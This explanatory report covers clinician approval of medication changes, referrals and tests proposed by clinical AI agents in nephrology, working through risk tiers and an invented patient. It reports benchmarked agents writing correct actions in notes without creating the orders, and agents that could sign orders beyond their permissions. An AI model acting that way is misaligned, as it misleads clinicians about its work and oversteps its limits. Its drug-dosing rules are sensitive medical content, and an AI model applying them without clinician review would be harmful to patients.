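# Clinician approval of medication changes, nephrology referrals and diagnostic tests proposed by clinical AI agents

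## What does it mean for a clinical AI agent to need a clinician's approval?

A clinical AI agent is software that follows patient data over time, plans steps towards a clinical goal, and proposes or carries out actions within set limits. Some of those actions are administrative, such as listing the blood tests that a patient has missed. Others change the patient's care, for example by altering a dose, arranging a specialist appointment or adding a test. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) sets out a roadmap for such software in nephrology, the branch of medicine that deals with the kidneys. Under this roadmap, an agent may prepare medication adjustments based on guideline criteria, nephrology consultations for declining kidney function, and additional diagnostic tests, but a clinician must approve them first.

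Clinician approval is a licensed clinician's decision to accept a recommendation, with or without changes, before a person or system carries it out. Descriptions of approval can easily leave this timing unclear.

### Agents, risk scores, alerts and chatbots

Older kinds of software also react to kidney data, but an agent differs from them mainly in what happens after the first output. A risk score uses the data available at one moment to calculate a probability, for instance of kidney failure, and a clinician has to decide what to do about it. A rule-based alert fires when a value crosses a preset threshold, and fires again next week if the value is still past it, regardless of what anyone did in between. A chatbot built on a large language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) can discuss the value at length, but only once someone asks. Chu, Shen and colleagues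 (2026) point out in *Agentic AI in Dermatology* that with passive tools of this sort, the user has to start every exchange, supply all the context and interpret the output.

An agent keeps track of the patient's condition, breaks a goal such as slowing kidney disease into tasks, and returns to those tasks as new data arrive, without needing to be prompted. Chu and colleagues report that agents at Ochsner Health, an American health system, continuously review primary care doctors' patient lists and contact patients about screening and laboratory monitoring.

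Thongprayoon and colleagues also list learning from feedback among the defining properties of an agent, but they expect most clinical systems to learn through supervised updates, with each new version evaluated before it goes into use. They think unrestricted learning during use is unlikely to be appropriate for high-risk decisions. A clinician who rejects a proposal should therefore not expect the agent to behave differently the next day, beyond having the rejection on record.

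The boundaries are less clear in hospitals than on paper. The roadmap's comparison table lists predictive models as having no workflow integration, yet its passage on sudden kidney injury describes prediction models that run inside electronic health records. Vendors also use the word "agent" loosely. Oracle sells a product called Clinical AI Agent, and the new features reported in TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features*, from August 2026, were dictation, chart summaries and billing code suggestions (Oracle had added automated order creation earlier in the year). Much less of the literature qualifies under a strict definition. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, a systematic review from November 2026, counted only 12 of its 58 sources as core evidence on agents.

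Software that needs a clinician's approval for everything it proposes can still be an agent if it pursues a goal, keeps context, selects its next step and adjusts that step to what it finds. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, treats the degree of autonomy as a separate question from whether something is an agent, which seems right.

### Four kidney terms and an invented patient

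The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) measures kidney function in mL/min/1.73 m². Laboratories calculate it from a blood test, and a lower number means weaker kidneys. The albumin-to-creatinine ratio measures protein leaking through the kidneys into the urine, in mg/g, and a higher number is worse. Chronic kidney disease (CKD) is abnormal kidney structure or function that has lasted at least three months. Acute kidney injury (AKI) is a fall in kidney function over hours or days, which leaves far less time for review.

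The running example is an invented patient, a 64-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her eGFR has fallen by about a fifth in fourteen months, from 52 to 41. Her albumin-to-creatinine ratio is 380 mg/g, her potassium is 4.7 mmol/L and her blood pressure is 142/84. She takes metformin, a diabetes drug, at 1,000 mg twice daily, and lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that also protects the kidneys, at 10 mg daily. She does not take an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of diabetes drug that also slows the loss of kidney function.

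Neither two eGFR readings taken fourteen months apart nor a risk score calculated from today's values can distinguish a slow decline in kidney function from a sharp drop last week. An agent with access to the readings between those two dates could tell them apart, which is a fair example of what following data over time is supposed to add.

### One prescription, from blood test to follow-up

Suppose the agent proposes starting an SGLT2 inhibitor for this patient. (Whether guidelines and contraindications support that proposal is discussed later.) When the laboratory posts the new eGFR of 41, the agent compares it with the earlier value, retrieves the urine result and reads the medication list. It does this without a clinician, and none of these steps changes the patient's treatment.

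The agent next makes a recommendation, which is a specific action for one patient, with the reasons for it. "Start this drug at this dose, because of these results" is a recommendation, while "Kidney function is declining" is an observation. A recommendation still has no effect on the patient until someone acts on it.

Unlike a system that only gives advice, the agent may then turn the recommendation into a draft order, with the drug, dose, frequency and pharmacy filled in. The order has no effect until a clinician signs it, but signing takes only a single click.

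*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve language models could search patient records and create medication orders, test orders and referrals, the three kinds of action that the roadmap reserves for approval. The models worked in a test version of health-record software on 100 tasks adapted from real electronic consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Scripts checked which orders existed in the record, and language models graded much of the reasoning and the written notes. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. The top score in nephrology and urology was 33%, but this figure is rough because that group seems to contain only about eight tasks.

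These scores date from May 2026, and newer models may well do better. The kinds of failure are more informative than the percentages. When Liu and colleagues looked closely at two of the strongest models, outright wrong conclusions were rare. More often, the agent's plan was broadly right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety caveat. Agents also commonly wrote the correct action in the note but never created the order. An approving clinician therefore has to notice what is missing from a plausible order, and may assume that a sensible note has a matching order when it doesn't. No clinician reviewed the agents' actions in these tests, so the results measure the quality of what would arrive for review, but not how much of it a reviewer would fix.

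The clinician can then accept, change or reject the order. Changing or rejecting it is an override, so a clinician who halves the proposed dose and signs has both approved an order and overridden the agent. Thongprayoon and colleagues want clinicians to be able to override the agent at any point with minimal effort, and they regard overrides as an expected part of safe practice, not as system failures.

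Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, require authorization that is explicit, informed and case-specific, and given before the action is released. On a natural reading, "explicit" rules out an order that goes ahead because nobody objected within 24 hours. "Informed" rules out a signature from someone who has not seen the grounds for the proposal. "Case-specific" rules out a standing policy that lets the agent start a drug in every patient who meets certain criteria. A hospital might have good reasons to adopt such a policy, but calling it approval would hide the fact that it delegates the decision to the agent.

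The popular terms for this are used more loosely. A diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who supervises independently acting software and steps in if needed. Approval in the roadmap's sense means having a human "in the loop". But *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) uses "on the loop" for an agent that prepares low-risk packages of work for clinicians to review, which sounds much like AMIA's "in the loop". It is safer to ask what happens if the clinician does nothing. If the action needs approval, it doesn't happen, and the order stays a draft.

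Execution is the step at which the action takes effect. The prescription is executed when the signed order reaches the pharmacy, a referral when the request reaches the nephrology clinic, and a test order when it reaches the laboratory. A single mouse click often both approves and executes an action, which is one reason people confuse the two, but an order can be approved and not yet executed if it is waiting for an insurer's consent or fails to transmit.

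Thongprayoon and colleagues report that in many current systems, the agent can write only draft documents and suggested orders to the health record. Permissions have to enforce that limit, because agents are gaining the technical ability to go further. Landi (2026), in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*, describes agents that operate health-record systems and insurers' portals, with referrals among the first uses. An agent that can operate these systems can presumably also click "sign" unless its permissions prevent it.

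The last stage is checking whether the patient collected the drug and what her eGFR and potassium are some weeks later. The agent can gather these results by itself, but if they point to a further change, such as stopping the new drug, that is a new recommendation and needs its own approval. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, published in November 2026, makes the general point that an authorization given at the outset may not remain sufficient as a patient's condition changes. The same problem can arise before the prescription is issued. If the draft waits three weeks for a signature and the patient falls ill with vomiting in the meantime, the reasons attached to it no longer reflect her condition.

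### The roadmap's three tiers

Thongprayoon and colleagues sort an agent's actions by clinical risk and potential effect on the patient. In this report, "moderate-risk action" refers to their middle tier, actions that the agent may prepare but that a clinician must approve before they are carried out.

| Tier | Examples in the roadmap | For the invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, within limits set by the institution | Watching laboratory values and trends; finding missing tests; organising data over time; drafting documents | Registering the fall in eGFR from 52 to 41; drafting a summary of it |
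| Clinician approval before execution | Medication adjustments by guideline criteria; nephrology consultation for declining kidney function; additional diagnostic tests | A new prescription; a referral; a repeat urine test |
| Clinician authority | Starting or stopping immunosuppressive therapy; dialysis changes that affect blood pressure and circulation; escalating care in critical illness | Nothing at present |

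A clinician makes the final decision in both of the lower rows, but the agent's role differs. In the approval tier, the agent can prepare the complete action, and the clinician releases it by approving it. In the authority tier, the agent only provides decision support. It may assemble a transplant patient's drug levels and biopsy findings, but the decision to stop an immunosuppressant starts with the clinician. Presumably the clinician also writes that order from scratch, though the roadmap leaves this open.

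The roadmap's wording separates the tiers less clearly than the table does. It describes the top tier as decisions that "directly affect diagnosis or treatment", and raising the invented patient's lisinopril from 10 mg to 20 mg plainly affects her treatment. Read literally, the definition would move every medication adjustment from the middle tier to the top one. The roadmap's examples are therefore a better guide to the intended tiers than its definition.

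Diagnostic tests raise a similar problem. A footnote lists "suggesting follow-up testing" among the actions an agent may take on its own, while the main text lists suggesting additional tests among the tasks that need confirmation. The two passages are consistent if only ordering the test requires approval. The agent could then tell a clinician, without anyone's permission, that a repeat urine test looks worthwhile, but the laboratory would receive no order until the clinician agreed.

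*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) draws the line in roughly the same place. An agent that monitors patients after surgery may fetch laboratory results and assess trends by itself, but must consult a clinician before it adjusts a dose or orders imaging. The roadmap's thresholds can vary between institutions, with stricter ones expected in intensive care than in the routine monitoring of chronic disease. The American Medical Association's non-binding framework of October 2026 likewise leaves providers to define what an AI system may do and under whose oversight, according to Kallur's summary, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Besides approval, the roadmap calls for fixed safety rules, written in ordinary code, that block certain orders whatever the language model proposes.

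The roadmap is a proposal, presented as a narrative review with a conceptual framework. Thongprayoon and colleagues chose publications to illustrate their themes and did not search the literature systematically. They tested no system and analysed no new data, and they say that pilot and trial data on such agents are limited and that parts of the framework still need empirical validation. So the roadmap cannot show that patients do better when medication changes, nephrology referrals and diagnostic tests need a clinician's approval, or that the three belong in the same tier. Dinc and Ardic's agreement adds only limited support, because theirs is a viewpoint article built on illustrative scenarios. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, from June 2026, describes the clinical AI agents now in use as still substantially supervised by humans, and finds that existing governance frameworks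 do not clearly define what level of review remains meaningful as agents become more autonomous.

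## What makes an action low, moderate or high risk?

A hospital can't tell from the roadmap's three tiers where to place an action the roadmap doesn't mention, or why a dose change and a blood test should be in the same tier. Other published schemes use much the same factors, but they rate an ordinary dose change anywhere from the middle of the scale to the top.

### The factors

The most obvious factor is how badly a wrong action could harm the patient. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, a narrative review, classifies uses by their clinical consequences, regardless of how sophisticated the model is. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, set the tier by the highest plausible harm in the intended workflow. Their rule ignores probability, so a plausible severe harm leads to the same tier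 whether it occurs once in fifty cases or once in fifty thousand.

Probability is left out for a practical reason: it is rarely known. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure*, propose a four-tier framework called HF-IA, but it is purely conceptual and gives no probabilities of harm. Benchmarks such as PhysicianBench don't provide them either, because a failed task may not lead to harm. For example, an agent may leave a monitoring plan out of a note, but the patient may be unharmed if a nurse books the test anyway.

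Harm also depends on whether someone can undo the error and how soon anyone notices it. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, an editorial from a hospital in Costa Rica, recommends more human review as the severity, irreversibility and monitoring complexity of an action increase (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026). Monitoring matters because some errors cause no symptoms at first. A patient whose blood pressure drug is too strong may feel dizzy within days, but one whose diabetes drug is too weak may feel nothing for months.

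The chronic-care framework in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) classifies a patient as stalled if treatment has produced no meaningful improvement after about eight weeks for high blood pressure, or sixteen weeks for type 2 diabetes on metformin. An ineffective change could easily go unnoticed for about that long.

Slow detection of errors is worse with software than with one doctor, because an agent can repeat the same mistake in every patient who fits the pattern. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues discuss MIRA, an experimental agent that wrote prescriptions in a simulated health record. The prescription field it most often got wrong was the route, which is how the drug enters the body. They warn that such seemingly minor weaknesses may matter once a system repeats them at scale.

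Doing nothing can hurt the patient too. *BehaviorSFT* (Kim, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off for clinical agents. A passive agent may fail to flag a dangerous laboratory value, while one that interrupts too often teaches clinicians to ignore it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that omissions, such as a missed potassium result, may be the most important errors. Thongprayoon and colleagues want evaluations to record the time from a worrying signal to a suitable response, and cases in which the agent should have alerted a clinician but didn't.

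The patient's condition and gaps in her record also affect the tier by changing the quantities above, so it helps to write those down first.

### Expected harm for three proposals

Let H be the expected harm of carrying out an action with no review at all. Each way in which the action can go wrong has a probability p, a weekly harm s for as long as the error continues, a number of weeks t until someone notices and corrects it, and a lasting harm L that no correction can undo. Then

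H = the sum, over all the possible errors, of p × (s × t + L)

Approval takes time, and the patient may need the action. If she needs it with probability n, and each week without it does harm b, then waiting w weeks for a signature costs

D = n × b × w

If the reviewer catches a fraction c of the errors, review prevents cH of harm and adds D. Review benefits the patient if cH is larger than D, so the wait must be shorter than cH/(nb) weeks.

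The numbers below are invented because none of these schemes includes real ones. One point of harm equals a week of mild ill health with no lasting effects.

Suppose the agent proposes halving the invented patient's metformin from 1,000 mg to 500 mg twice daily. She may not need the reduction, and her blood glucose may rise. With p = 0.1, s = 1 and the sixteen weeks from Singh and colleagues as t, this error contributes 1.6 points. A rarer but more serious possibility is that the pharmacy could add the new prescription to the old one, so that she takes 3,000 mg a day instead of the intended 1,000. Metformin can build up in people with weak kidneys and, rarely, cause a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. With a probability of 1 in 2,000 for that outcome and L = 1,000, this adds 0.5 points, bringing H to 2.1. If she does need the reduction (n = 0.9), a modest b of 0.1 makes each week of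 waiting a loss of 0.09.

An unnecessary referral to a nephrologist wastes a day of the patient's time and delays someone else's appointment. With p = 0.3 and L = 2, H is 0.6. Delaying a referral she needs is more serious, since lost kidney function often doesn't come back. With n = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the harm from waiting is 0.14 a week.

A repeat blood test for potassium and kidney function does little harm if she doesn't need it (p = 0.2 and L = 0.2, or 0.04 points). It could also give a misleading result that prompts an unnecessary change of treatment (p = 0.02 and L = 5, or 0.1 points). H is therefore 0.14 points. With n = 0.8 and b = 0.1, each week of waiting loses 0.08 points.

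| Proposal | Expected harm without review (H) | Harm per week of waiting | Longest wait at which review still helps, if it catches half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the metformin | 2.1 | 0.09 | About 12 weeks |
| Refer to nephrology | 0.6 | 0.14 | About 2 weeks |
| Repeat the blood test | 0.14 | 0.08 | About 6 days |

On these numbers, the metformin reduction is fifteen times as risky as the blood test, although the roadmap puts both in the same tier. That may be reasonable, since a tier has to cover a range of risks. The last column suggests that hospitals should care about how quickly approval happens as well as whether it happens. By this calculation, ordering a blood test without review is better than leaving the request in an inbox for two weeks, even before counting the clinician's time.

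Expected harm is least reliable when an action could cause a rare disaster. If the chance of the metformin overdose were 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 2,000, H would rise from 2.1 to 6.6, and nobody has measured that chance. This is the best argument for the rule that Xu and colleagues use, which is based only on the worst plausible harm. The trouble with their rule is that almost any action in a hospital can lead to disaster if one follows the chain of events far enough, even a blood test, which can give a misleading potassium result. I would not trust either method alone. The worst case is a reasonable way to set a minimum tier for actions with permanent consequences, and expected harm is more useful for comparing actions whose errors can be corrected.

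### Where the published schemes put a dose change

Zhu and colleagues sort HF-IA's tasks into four risk tiers. Flagging a missing follow-up appointment is low risk, and software may do it automatically. Suggesting an overdue kidney test after a medication change is medium risk and needs a clinician's confirmation. Making a diagnosis, starting a drug and adjusting a dose are high risk. Emergencies such as shock or severe hyperkalaemia (a dangerously high potassium level) are critical, and the clinician takes charge.

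Xu and colleagues label their tiers R0 to R3. R0 covers administrative work, where errors mostly cause logistical or privacy problems. R1 covers information for patients, R2 covers support for clinical decisions, and R3 covers direct interventions and time-critical actions that could cause immediate harm. All three of the roadmap's moderate-risk proposals are R2 under these definitions, because each can influence diagnosis or treatment even if a clinician signs off on it.

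Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues generally regard AI in medication use as a high-risk intervention. They allow lower-risk support, such as summarising a medication history or spotting missing monitoring, but require both a pharmacist and a prescriber to validate every dose adjustment. *From Algorithm to Bedside* offers clinicians a simpler traffic-light scheme, with treatment prompts in the yellow zone and autonomous prescribing in the red.

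| Scheme | Medication change | Tests, referrals and related tasks | What the medication tier demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thongprayoon and colleagues | Middle tier | Additional tests and nephrology consultations: middle tier | Clinician approval before execution |
| Zhu and colleagues | High | Overdue kidney monitoring: medium | A human in the loop |
| Xu and colleagues | R2 by definition | R2 by definition | Human sign-off, if the agent drafts the order |
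| Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues | High | Spotting missing monitoring: lower risk | Pharmacist and prescriber validation |
| Singh and colleagues | Standard increase: review with a default; new drug: decision required | Laboratory orders and referrals: clinical actions | Standard increase: no reply needed, as the order goes ahead after a set period; new drug: an explicit decision |
| *From Algorithm to Bedside* | Treatment prompts: yellow; autonomous prescribing: red | Diagnostic suggestions: yellow | For yellow, local validation and mandatory human review |
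| *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* | Drug dosing: Tier 3 | Triage: Tier 3 | No routine clinical use |

Much of the disagreement is about labels. Raising the invented patient's lisinopril from 10 mg to 20 mg is moderate risk in the roadmap and high risk in HF-IA, but both require a clinician to agree to it. Other differences are substantive. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues require a second professional, while Singh and colleagues' framework can release the order without a reply from anyone.

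Some of the schemes also count the amount of supervision as part of an action's risk. "Autonomous prescribing" is red because it is autonomous, and R3 includes direct interventions by the agent. This is reasonable for describing danger, but it is circular for deciding whether an action needs approval. Requiring a clinician to sign a dose change can lower its risk tier, and a hospital could then cite the lower tier as a reason to drop the signature. Calculating H as if nobody will review the action avoids this problem.

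Commercial interests matter most for the framework from Singh and colleagues. All seven authors list Altitude, a chronic-care company, as their affiliation. They designed the agent's rewards around ACCESS, a US Medicare payment model that pays participating organisations if at least half of their patients reach set targets for control or improvement. They also cite actuarial modelling in which about 60% of a chronic-care platform's value comes from shortening the time that patients' conditions stay uncontrolled. Such a company stands to gain if fewer treatment changes wait for a signature. This is a reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't refute the proposal.

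Xu and colleagues work at universities, and Zhu and colleagues work at universities and a hospital. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues work in a hospital's research and pharmacy departments, so they have a professional stake in a framework that gives pharmacists more authority. *BehaviorSFT* has fourteen authors, two of whom work at Google, but this section uses the paper only for its point about inaction.

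### If a clinician decides either way, what separates moderate from high?

HF-IA's medium-risk and high-risk tiers are hard to tell apart. Medium-risk tasks need "clinician confirmation" and high-risk tasks stay "human-in-the-loop", but Zhu and colleagues don't explain how a doctor would act differently under the two. Their summary table rates diagnostic support as medium-high with clinician confirmation, while their text lists diagnosis as high risk. The critical tier is clearer, since the clinician leads and the hospital needs an emergency route ready.

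The agent prepares the action in the roadmap's approval tier, whereas the clinician presumably prepares it in the tier above. Having to produce an answer rather than check one should make it harder for the clinician to agree without thinking. But a doctor who writes an order from scratch can mistype a dose that software would have filled in correctly, and none of these papers tests which risk is larger.

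Hospitals can also vary who reviews the AI's output. *Generative AI Needs a Pilot* proposes advanced practice nurses as the first reviewers in primary care, but leaves medication changes, diagnoses and executable orders to an authorised clinician. Combining this with the two-person rule from Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues gives three workable levels of review: a nurse screens a draft message to a patient, a prescriber signs a routine order, and a pharmacist and a prescriber both check a change to an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding at the wrong dose).

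Xu and colleagues use a separate scale for autonomy, from an agent that only suggests (A0) to one that completes tasks without step-by-step approval (A3). Drafting an order for signature is A1. They found no fully autonomous A3 system in use among the work they reviewed. With two scales, a hospital can classify an action as dangerous without also deciding how much autonomy the agent gets. It can then add controls, such as the standard checklist that Xu and colleagues suggest for high-impact drafts.

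A hospital can test its risk tiers by checking whether the high tier requires anything of a reviewer that the moderate tier doesn't. If not, the two tiers are the same in practice. A prescriber could reasonably approve the hypothetical patient's lisinopril increase from a prepared draft, but a specialist deciding whether to stop a transplant patient's immunosuppressant should not have an order already prepared for approval.

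### Does silence count as approval?

Singh and colleagues assign each proposed action to one of three routes. The agent may carry out operational tasks by itself, such as scheduling a visit or sending a refill reminder, if the risk is low, its confidence is high and the patient is of a familiar type. Under "clinician review with default", the system shows the clinician a recommended decision and goes ahead if nobody responds within a set period. This route covers actions such as standard medication increases for indications supported by guidelines. Under "clinician decision required", which covers actions such as starting a new drug, nothing happens until a clinician has reviewed the case.

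For the invented patient, raising the lisinopril could therefore go ahead by default, while starting an SGLT2 inhibitor would need an explicit decision. A routine blood test is harder to classify. Singh and colleagues count laboratory orders as clinical actions, so the test can't take the route for operational tasks. But if the test is low-risk and the agent proposes it with high confidence, it doesn't meet their conditions for the other routes either.

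The case for a default is that patients are harmed when recommendations go unanswered. The actuarial modelling behind the paper assumes that only 25% of recommended actions happen when an insurer runs the programme, and 50% when it is part of a doctor's practice. Doctors often leave treatment unchanged even though a patient's readings stay too high, which is called therapeutic inertia.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose that an agent proposes 100 dose increases, of which 10 are wrong. Clinicians read 60 in time, including 6 of the wrong ones, and catch 3 of those 6. If every order needs a signature, 3 wrong increases go ahead, but 36 correct ones are held up because nobody read them in time. If orders go ahead by default when no clinician responds, those 36 also go ahead, along with 4 more wrong ones. This default could easily do more good than harm where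 the errors are mild and someone will notice them quickly.

This is a reason to let the agent act, but it doesn't make silence a form of approval. A clinician who doesn't reply may have read the proposal and agreed, set it aside to think, or been on holiday, and the system can't tell which. Silence doesn't meet Liu and Liu's requirement that authorization be explicit and informed, even when the clinician agreed. A more accurate name for the arrangement would be delegated action with a right of veto.

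The unread proposals are also unlikely to be a random sample, although I assumed they were in my figures. Clinicians miss messages when they are overloaded or cover is poor, so the default removes their check at times when they are also less likely to catch a bad reaction to the drug.

A better use of the time limit would be to pass the proposal to another clinician when it runs out, leaving the order as a draft. Singh and colleagues' design does something similar for stalled patients, whose cases go to clinician review with higher priority while the agent continues with outreach and scheduling. Escalation shortens the wait w in the formula and keeps the fraction c of errors that a reviewer catches, but it needs a second clinician with time to spare, which many practices lack. Singh and colleagues did not test any of their routes, because that would have required a model of how clinicians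 respond. Their simulation compared ways of training the agent on artificial patients.

### Why the same action can change tier

Scheduling a follow-up visit is normally low risk. Zhu and colleagues point out that it becomes riskier if the patient has recently had low blood pressure, has severe symptoms or has rising creatinine (the blood marker laboratories use to calculate eGFR). Choosing a slot three weeks away then means judging that the patient can safely wait that long. HF-IA therefore assigns risk according to the patient's state, the missing information and the consequences of a mistake.

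The metformin reduction is a numerical example of the same effect. Suppose the invented patient has been vomiting for two days and her eGFR has dropped from 41 to 28. Continuing the full dose is now much more dangerous, so let b rise from 0.1 to 5 points a week and keep everything else the same. The longest useful wait for a review falls from about twelve weeks to under two days. She needs a clinician more than before, and sooner, so the proposal should reach someone by telephone rather than join a queue of routine drafts.

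Thongprayoon and colleagues warn that patients with few laboratory tests or fragmented records may look falsely stable to an automated system. A naive agent would find no high potassium result and put the patient in a lower risk tier, even though nobody had measured her potassium for a year. Zhu and colleagues want the system to check that the necessary data are present and current, and to block or downgrade the recommendation if they aren't. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues likewise think the right output may be a request for more information. If the invented patient's potassium result of 4.7 were fourteen months old, the agent should propose a blood test before returning to the lisinopril.

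An agent can be confident but wrong about kinds of patients that were rare in its training data, so Singh and colleagues send these cases to a clinician however confident the agent is.

An action's risk also depends on the setting and the resources available. In intensive care, a wrong dose can do permanent damage before anyone can reverse it, which helps to explain why the intensive care framework puts drug dosing in its top tier. In an outpatient clinic, there is often time to correct the dose. Zhu and colleagues say that a hospital without reliable medication records or timely laboratory results needs extra safeguards before it uses the high-risk parts of HF-IA. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues add that a review process that works in a well-staffed pharmacy may be unsafe in one with no protected time for checking.

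All this favours tiers that change with the patient, but someone or something has to change them. If the language model that writes the recommendation also sets its tier, one oversight can make both wrong. An agent that misses the note about vomiting will propose the wrong action and also classify it as routine. Singh and colleagues avoid part of this danger by basing the risk thresholds on clinical and regulatory constraints instead of letting the agent learn them. A hospital could go further by setting a minimum tier for each type of action, raising the tier automatically when the patient's condition changes or her data has gaps, and allowing only a person to lower it.

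## When should an agent propose a medication change?

An agent should propose a medication change if the patient qualifies for it, nothing rules it out, and the results behind both judgements are recent enough to rely on. The proposal also needs a dose and a plan for follow-up tests, which the language models in PhysicianBench often left out. Guidelines supply much of this, but they are written for doctors, who can fill gaps that a program can't.

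In kidney disease, the usual starting point is the 2024 chronic kidney disease guideline from Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), an international body. The guideline grades its recommendations by strength (1 for "we recommend", 2 for "we suggest") and by certainty of evidence, from A (high) to D (very low). It also gives ungraded advice, called practice points. A program that reduces all of these to yes or no will present a weak suggestion as firmly as a strong recommendation, so each rule should store its grade.

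### From guideline to rule

SGLT2 inhibitors are an easy case, because the guideline is clear about them. KDIGO recommends one (grade 1A) for people with type 2 diabetes, CKD and an eGFR of at least 20. A computer rule for this has five parts:

- **Eligibility:** type 2 diabetes, CKD that has lasted at least three months, and an eGFR of 20 or more.
- **Contraindications:** no history of ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, which these drugs can cause), and no prolonged fasting, surgery or critical illness at present.
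- **Recent data:** an eGFR that still describes the patient.
- **Dose:** for dapagliflozin, a common choice, 10 mg once a day.
- **Follow-up:** the patient's usual kidney tests, since KDIGO sees no need to monitor more often because of the drug.

Even here, a programmer has to make decisions that the guideline leaves open. The US label for dapagliflozin advises against starting it below an eGFR of 25, while KDIGO's limit for the class is 20, so the hospital must decide whether the agent should propose starting it for a patient with an eGFR of 22.

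It is harder to decide how recent the test results must be. KDIGO advises measuring eGFR and albuminuria at least once a year in people with CKD, but that monitoring schedule doesn't settle how old a result may be when someone starts a drug. Zhu and colleagues would not let software suggest raising the dose of a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist, a type of drug that raises potassium, without recent potassium and kidney results, but they don't define "recent". A fixed limit such as ninety days is easy to code but a poor guide, because last week's eGFR is already out of date if the patient began vomiting yesterday. It would be safer to require a result that is both under ninety days old and newer than the last relevant illness or dose change.

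The table gives the main limits for four treatments. Finerenone, the newest of them, is a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist that protects the kidneys in type 2 diabetes. The metformin limits come from its US label and KDIGO's 2022 diabetes guideline, and the rest come mostly from KDIGO's 2024 guideline.

| Drug | Who qualifies | Main limits | Dose | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | People with type 2 diabetes | Never below eGFR 30; no new starts at 30 to 45 | Half the usual maximum at eGFR 30 to 44 | Kidney function at least yearly; blood glucose |
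| ACE inhibitor, such as lisinopril | People with CKD, diabetes and albuminuria (1B) | No past angioedema (sudden swelling of the face or throat); no combination with an angiotensin receptor blocker | Highest approved dose that the patient tolerates | Blood pressure, creatinine and potassium within 2 to 4 weeks |
| SGLT2 inhibitor | People with type 2 diabetes, CKD and eGFR of at least 20 (1A) | A pause during fasting, surgery or critical illness | Usually one fixed dose | Usual monitoring |
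| Finerenone | People with type 2 diabetes and albuminuria despite the highest tolerated ACE inhibitor dose (2A) | eGFR above 25; potassium no higher than 4.8 mmol/L at the start; a pause above 5.5 | 10 mg at eGFR 25 to 59; 20 mg from 60 | Potassium after 1 month, then every 4 months |

Similar-looking numbers can also get mixed up. KDIGO advises continuing an ACE inhibitor unless creatinine rises by more than 30% within four weeks of starting it or raising the dose. A separate practice point calls for evaluation if kidney function itself falls by more than 30% after a patient starts a drug that alters blood flow in the kidney. These are different limits. In the standard formula, and in the range that matters here,

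new eGFR / old eGFR = (new creatinine / old creatinine)^−1.2

A 30% rise in creatinine therefore multiplies eGFR by 1.3^−1.2, or 0.73, a fall of only 27%. For eGFR to fall by 30%, creatinine has to rise by about 35%. If a patient's creatinine rises by 32%, she crosses the 30% limit for creatinine but not for eGFR, so a rule that tests eGFR instead of the creatinine limit in the guideline would let her continue without review.

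The rules also go out of date. In spring 2026, KDIGO invited comments on a draft diabetes and CKD guideline with a revised chapter on drug treatment. KDIGO describes the 2024 guideline as the current standard, but is updating its drug advice for people without diabetes. Each rule should be labelled with the guideline version it is based on, so that people know which rules to check when a new version comes out.

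### What the invented patient qualifies for

The patient takes 2,000 mg of metformin a day. With an eGFR of 41, she should take about half that, so the agent should propose 500 mg twice daily. It should prioritize this change because her current dose is already too high.

The cutoff should allow for normal variation in eGFR, though. Her next result could easily be 46, which is 12% higher and well within the 20% that KDIGO treats as expected variation. An agent that acted on that single result would then propose doubling the metformin again. Requiring two results above 45 before any increase would prevent this.

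She also qualifies for an SGLT2 inhibitor, which KDIGO recommends for adults with an eGFR of at least 20 and an albumin-to-creatinine ratio of at least 200, whether or not they have diabetes. The drug won't make up for the lost metformin, however, because SGLT2 inhibitors lower blood glucose only weakly at an eGFR of 41. Her record contains no HbA1c, the usual measure of long-term blood glucose, so the agent can't tell whether she can manage with less diabetes treatment or will need another drug.

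Her lisinopril dose is well below the usual maximum of 40 mg. Her blood pressure, 142/84, is above KDIGO's suggested systolic target of under 120, but her albuminuria alone is a reason to raise the dose. KDIGO advises the highest tolerated dose because the trials that showed a benefit used such doses. If a second systolic reading were 128, there would still be a case for 20 mg, though a weaker one.

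A statin also belongs on the list. KDIGO recommends one (1A), alone or with ezetimibe, for adults aged 50 or over with an eGFR below 60, and this patient isn't taking one. An agent meant to slow kidney disease could easily miss this, because statins mainly protect the heart and blood vessels.

She doesn't qualify for finerenone yet because she hasn't reached her highest tolerated dose of lisinopril. Her diabetes, eGFR, albuminuria and potassium all fit, so a program that checked only those four would propose 10 mg today. Raising her lisinopril dose may push her potassium from 4.7 to 4.9, above KDIGO's limit of 4.8 for starting finerenone but below the limit of 5.0 that KDIGO attributes to the US regulator.

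| Proposal | Does she qualify? | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin from 1,000 mg to 500 mg twice daily | Yes | Now |
| A new SGLT2 inhibitor | Yes | Now |
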